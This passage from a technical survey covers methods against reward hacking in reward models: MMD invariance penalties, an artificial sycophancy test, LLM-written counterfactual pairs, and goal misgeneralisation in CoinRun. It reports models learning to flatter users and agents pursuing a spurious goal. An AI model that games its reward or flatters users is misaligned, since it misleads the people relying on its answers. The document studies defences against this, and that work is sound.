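Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, change the reward model itself. They want counterfactual invariance, meaning that an answer's reward would stay the same if a spurious feature $Z$, such as its length, had been different. Testing this directly would require two versions of each answer that differ only in $Z$, which are hard to produce. Their method instead enforces a consequence that holds under their causal assumptions, that the reward is statistically independent of $Z$. It sorts answers into bins by $Z$ and adds a penalty to the reward model's usual loss:

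$$\lambda \sum_{m, m'} \operatorname{MMD}\big(P_m(r),\, P_{m'}(r)\big).$$

$P_m(r)$ is the distribution of rewards in bin $m$, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two distributions are. The bins serve as environments. An "unconditional" version compares all answers, while a "conditional" one compares preferred answers with each other and rejected answers with each other.

The main test of flattery was artificial: the prompts suggested an answer, and the researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response 80% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the resulting rewards and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced that share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to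 19.8%.

The conditional version should do better here, for the reason given in the fourth section. Responses with the phrase are preferred 80% of the time and those without it 20% of the time, so even a reward model that scored responses only on quality would give higher scores to those with the phrase. The unconditional penalty would treat that difference as bias.

The measure exaggerates the improvement, however, because a single response without the phrase removes a prompt from the count. If every response had the same independent chance of containing the phrase, 92.7% would correspond to a 99.8% chance per response, and 19.8% would still correspond to 96.8%. Prompts surely differ, so the true rate may be much lower, but it can't be calculated from the published percentages.

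Other tests show that reducing bias can lower accuracy. Wang and colleagues trained models to classify reviews in which one topic, such as music in film reviews, always accompanied a positive verdict. The conditional penalty reduced the bias towards that topic in all nine cases. On the film reviews, it also lowered average accuracy from about 74% to 59%, while the unconditional penalty raised accuracy to 88% but left more of the bias. In the tests on length bias, stronger penalties moved shorter answers up the ranking, and both the conditional and unconditional versions gave better win rates than an ordinary reward model with a simple length penalty.

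### Pairs written by a language model

Someone has to name the spurious feature before Wang and colleagues' method can penalise it. *Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) makes a similar complaint about invariance penalties and counterfactual data in general, that they often depend on outside annotation. Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, asks instead for the features that *should* matter, which are fewer and easier to list. A language model names them, for example factual accuracy and relevance, and then writes two kinds of training pair:

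- In causal pairs, it rewrites an answer to make one of these features better or worse, and the better version gets the higher label.
- In neutral pairs, two existing answers appear under an unrelated question, and the label is a tie.

The neutral pairs address side effects of the rewriting. Rewriting an answer to be less accurate may also shorten it, so the causal pair alone could teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. When the same two answers are paired with an unrelated question, neither is relevant, but one is still longer. If the reward is a weighted sum of relevance and length, training the model to score them equally forces the weight on length to zero. A large network can instead learn to ignore length in irrelevant answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

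Srivastava and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, including up to 13.2% on its safety questions and 7.2% on reasoning. The reward model also chose better answers from large sets of candidates, where unusual flaws are more likely to appear. As with the invariant pairs for images in the eighth section, the results depend on the quality of the pairs. If the language model that writes them associates length with accuracy, its "improved" answers will carry that bias into training.

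*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) also strengthens the wanted signal. The method estimates how well an answer matches the intention of the prompt by trying to predict the prompt from the answer, and adds this score to the training loss. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6% over an ordinary reward model.

None of these language-model studies uses IRM's own objective. The closest methods, the variance penalty and the matching of rewards across bins, were tested on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024. How such penalties behave in the much larger models of 2026 is still unknown.

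### When training cannot separate the goal from a correlate

Even a correct reward can fail to determine which goal an agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, as skilfully as before. In this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, the agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

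The training levels vary in layout, and *CoinRun* (2023) used 100,000 of them in its replication. In every level, though, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earn the same reward, so a penalty that compares returns between levels cannot distinguish the two goals, however many levels there are.

Varying the position of the coin removes the ambiguity. The more often the original researchers placed it at random in training, the less often the agent pursued the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over only the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere.

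Even then, an invariance penalty would probably not add much. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels in one environment and 10% in another, and an agent that runs to the end misses all of those coins. It succeeds in 98% of levels in the first environment and 90% in the second, while an agent that seeks the coin can succeed every time in both. V-REx would penalise the first agent for this difference, but ordinary training already favours seeking the coin, because doing so earns more reward on average. In this respect, CoinRun resembles Colored MNIST without label noise, where the invariant feature is enough to predict the label perfectly. In practice, the agent may still adopt the shortcut if the exceptions are so rare that it seldom learns from them.

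As another remedy, the *CoinRun* study continued training its agent without rewards in levels with the coin in new places, and the agent then pursued the coin correctly. This is closer to domain adaptation than to domain generalisation, because the developers had to know which change was coming and supply levels that contained it.
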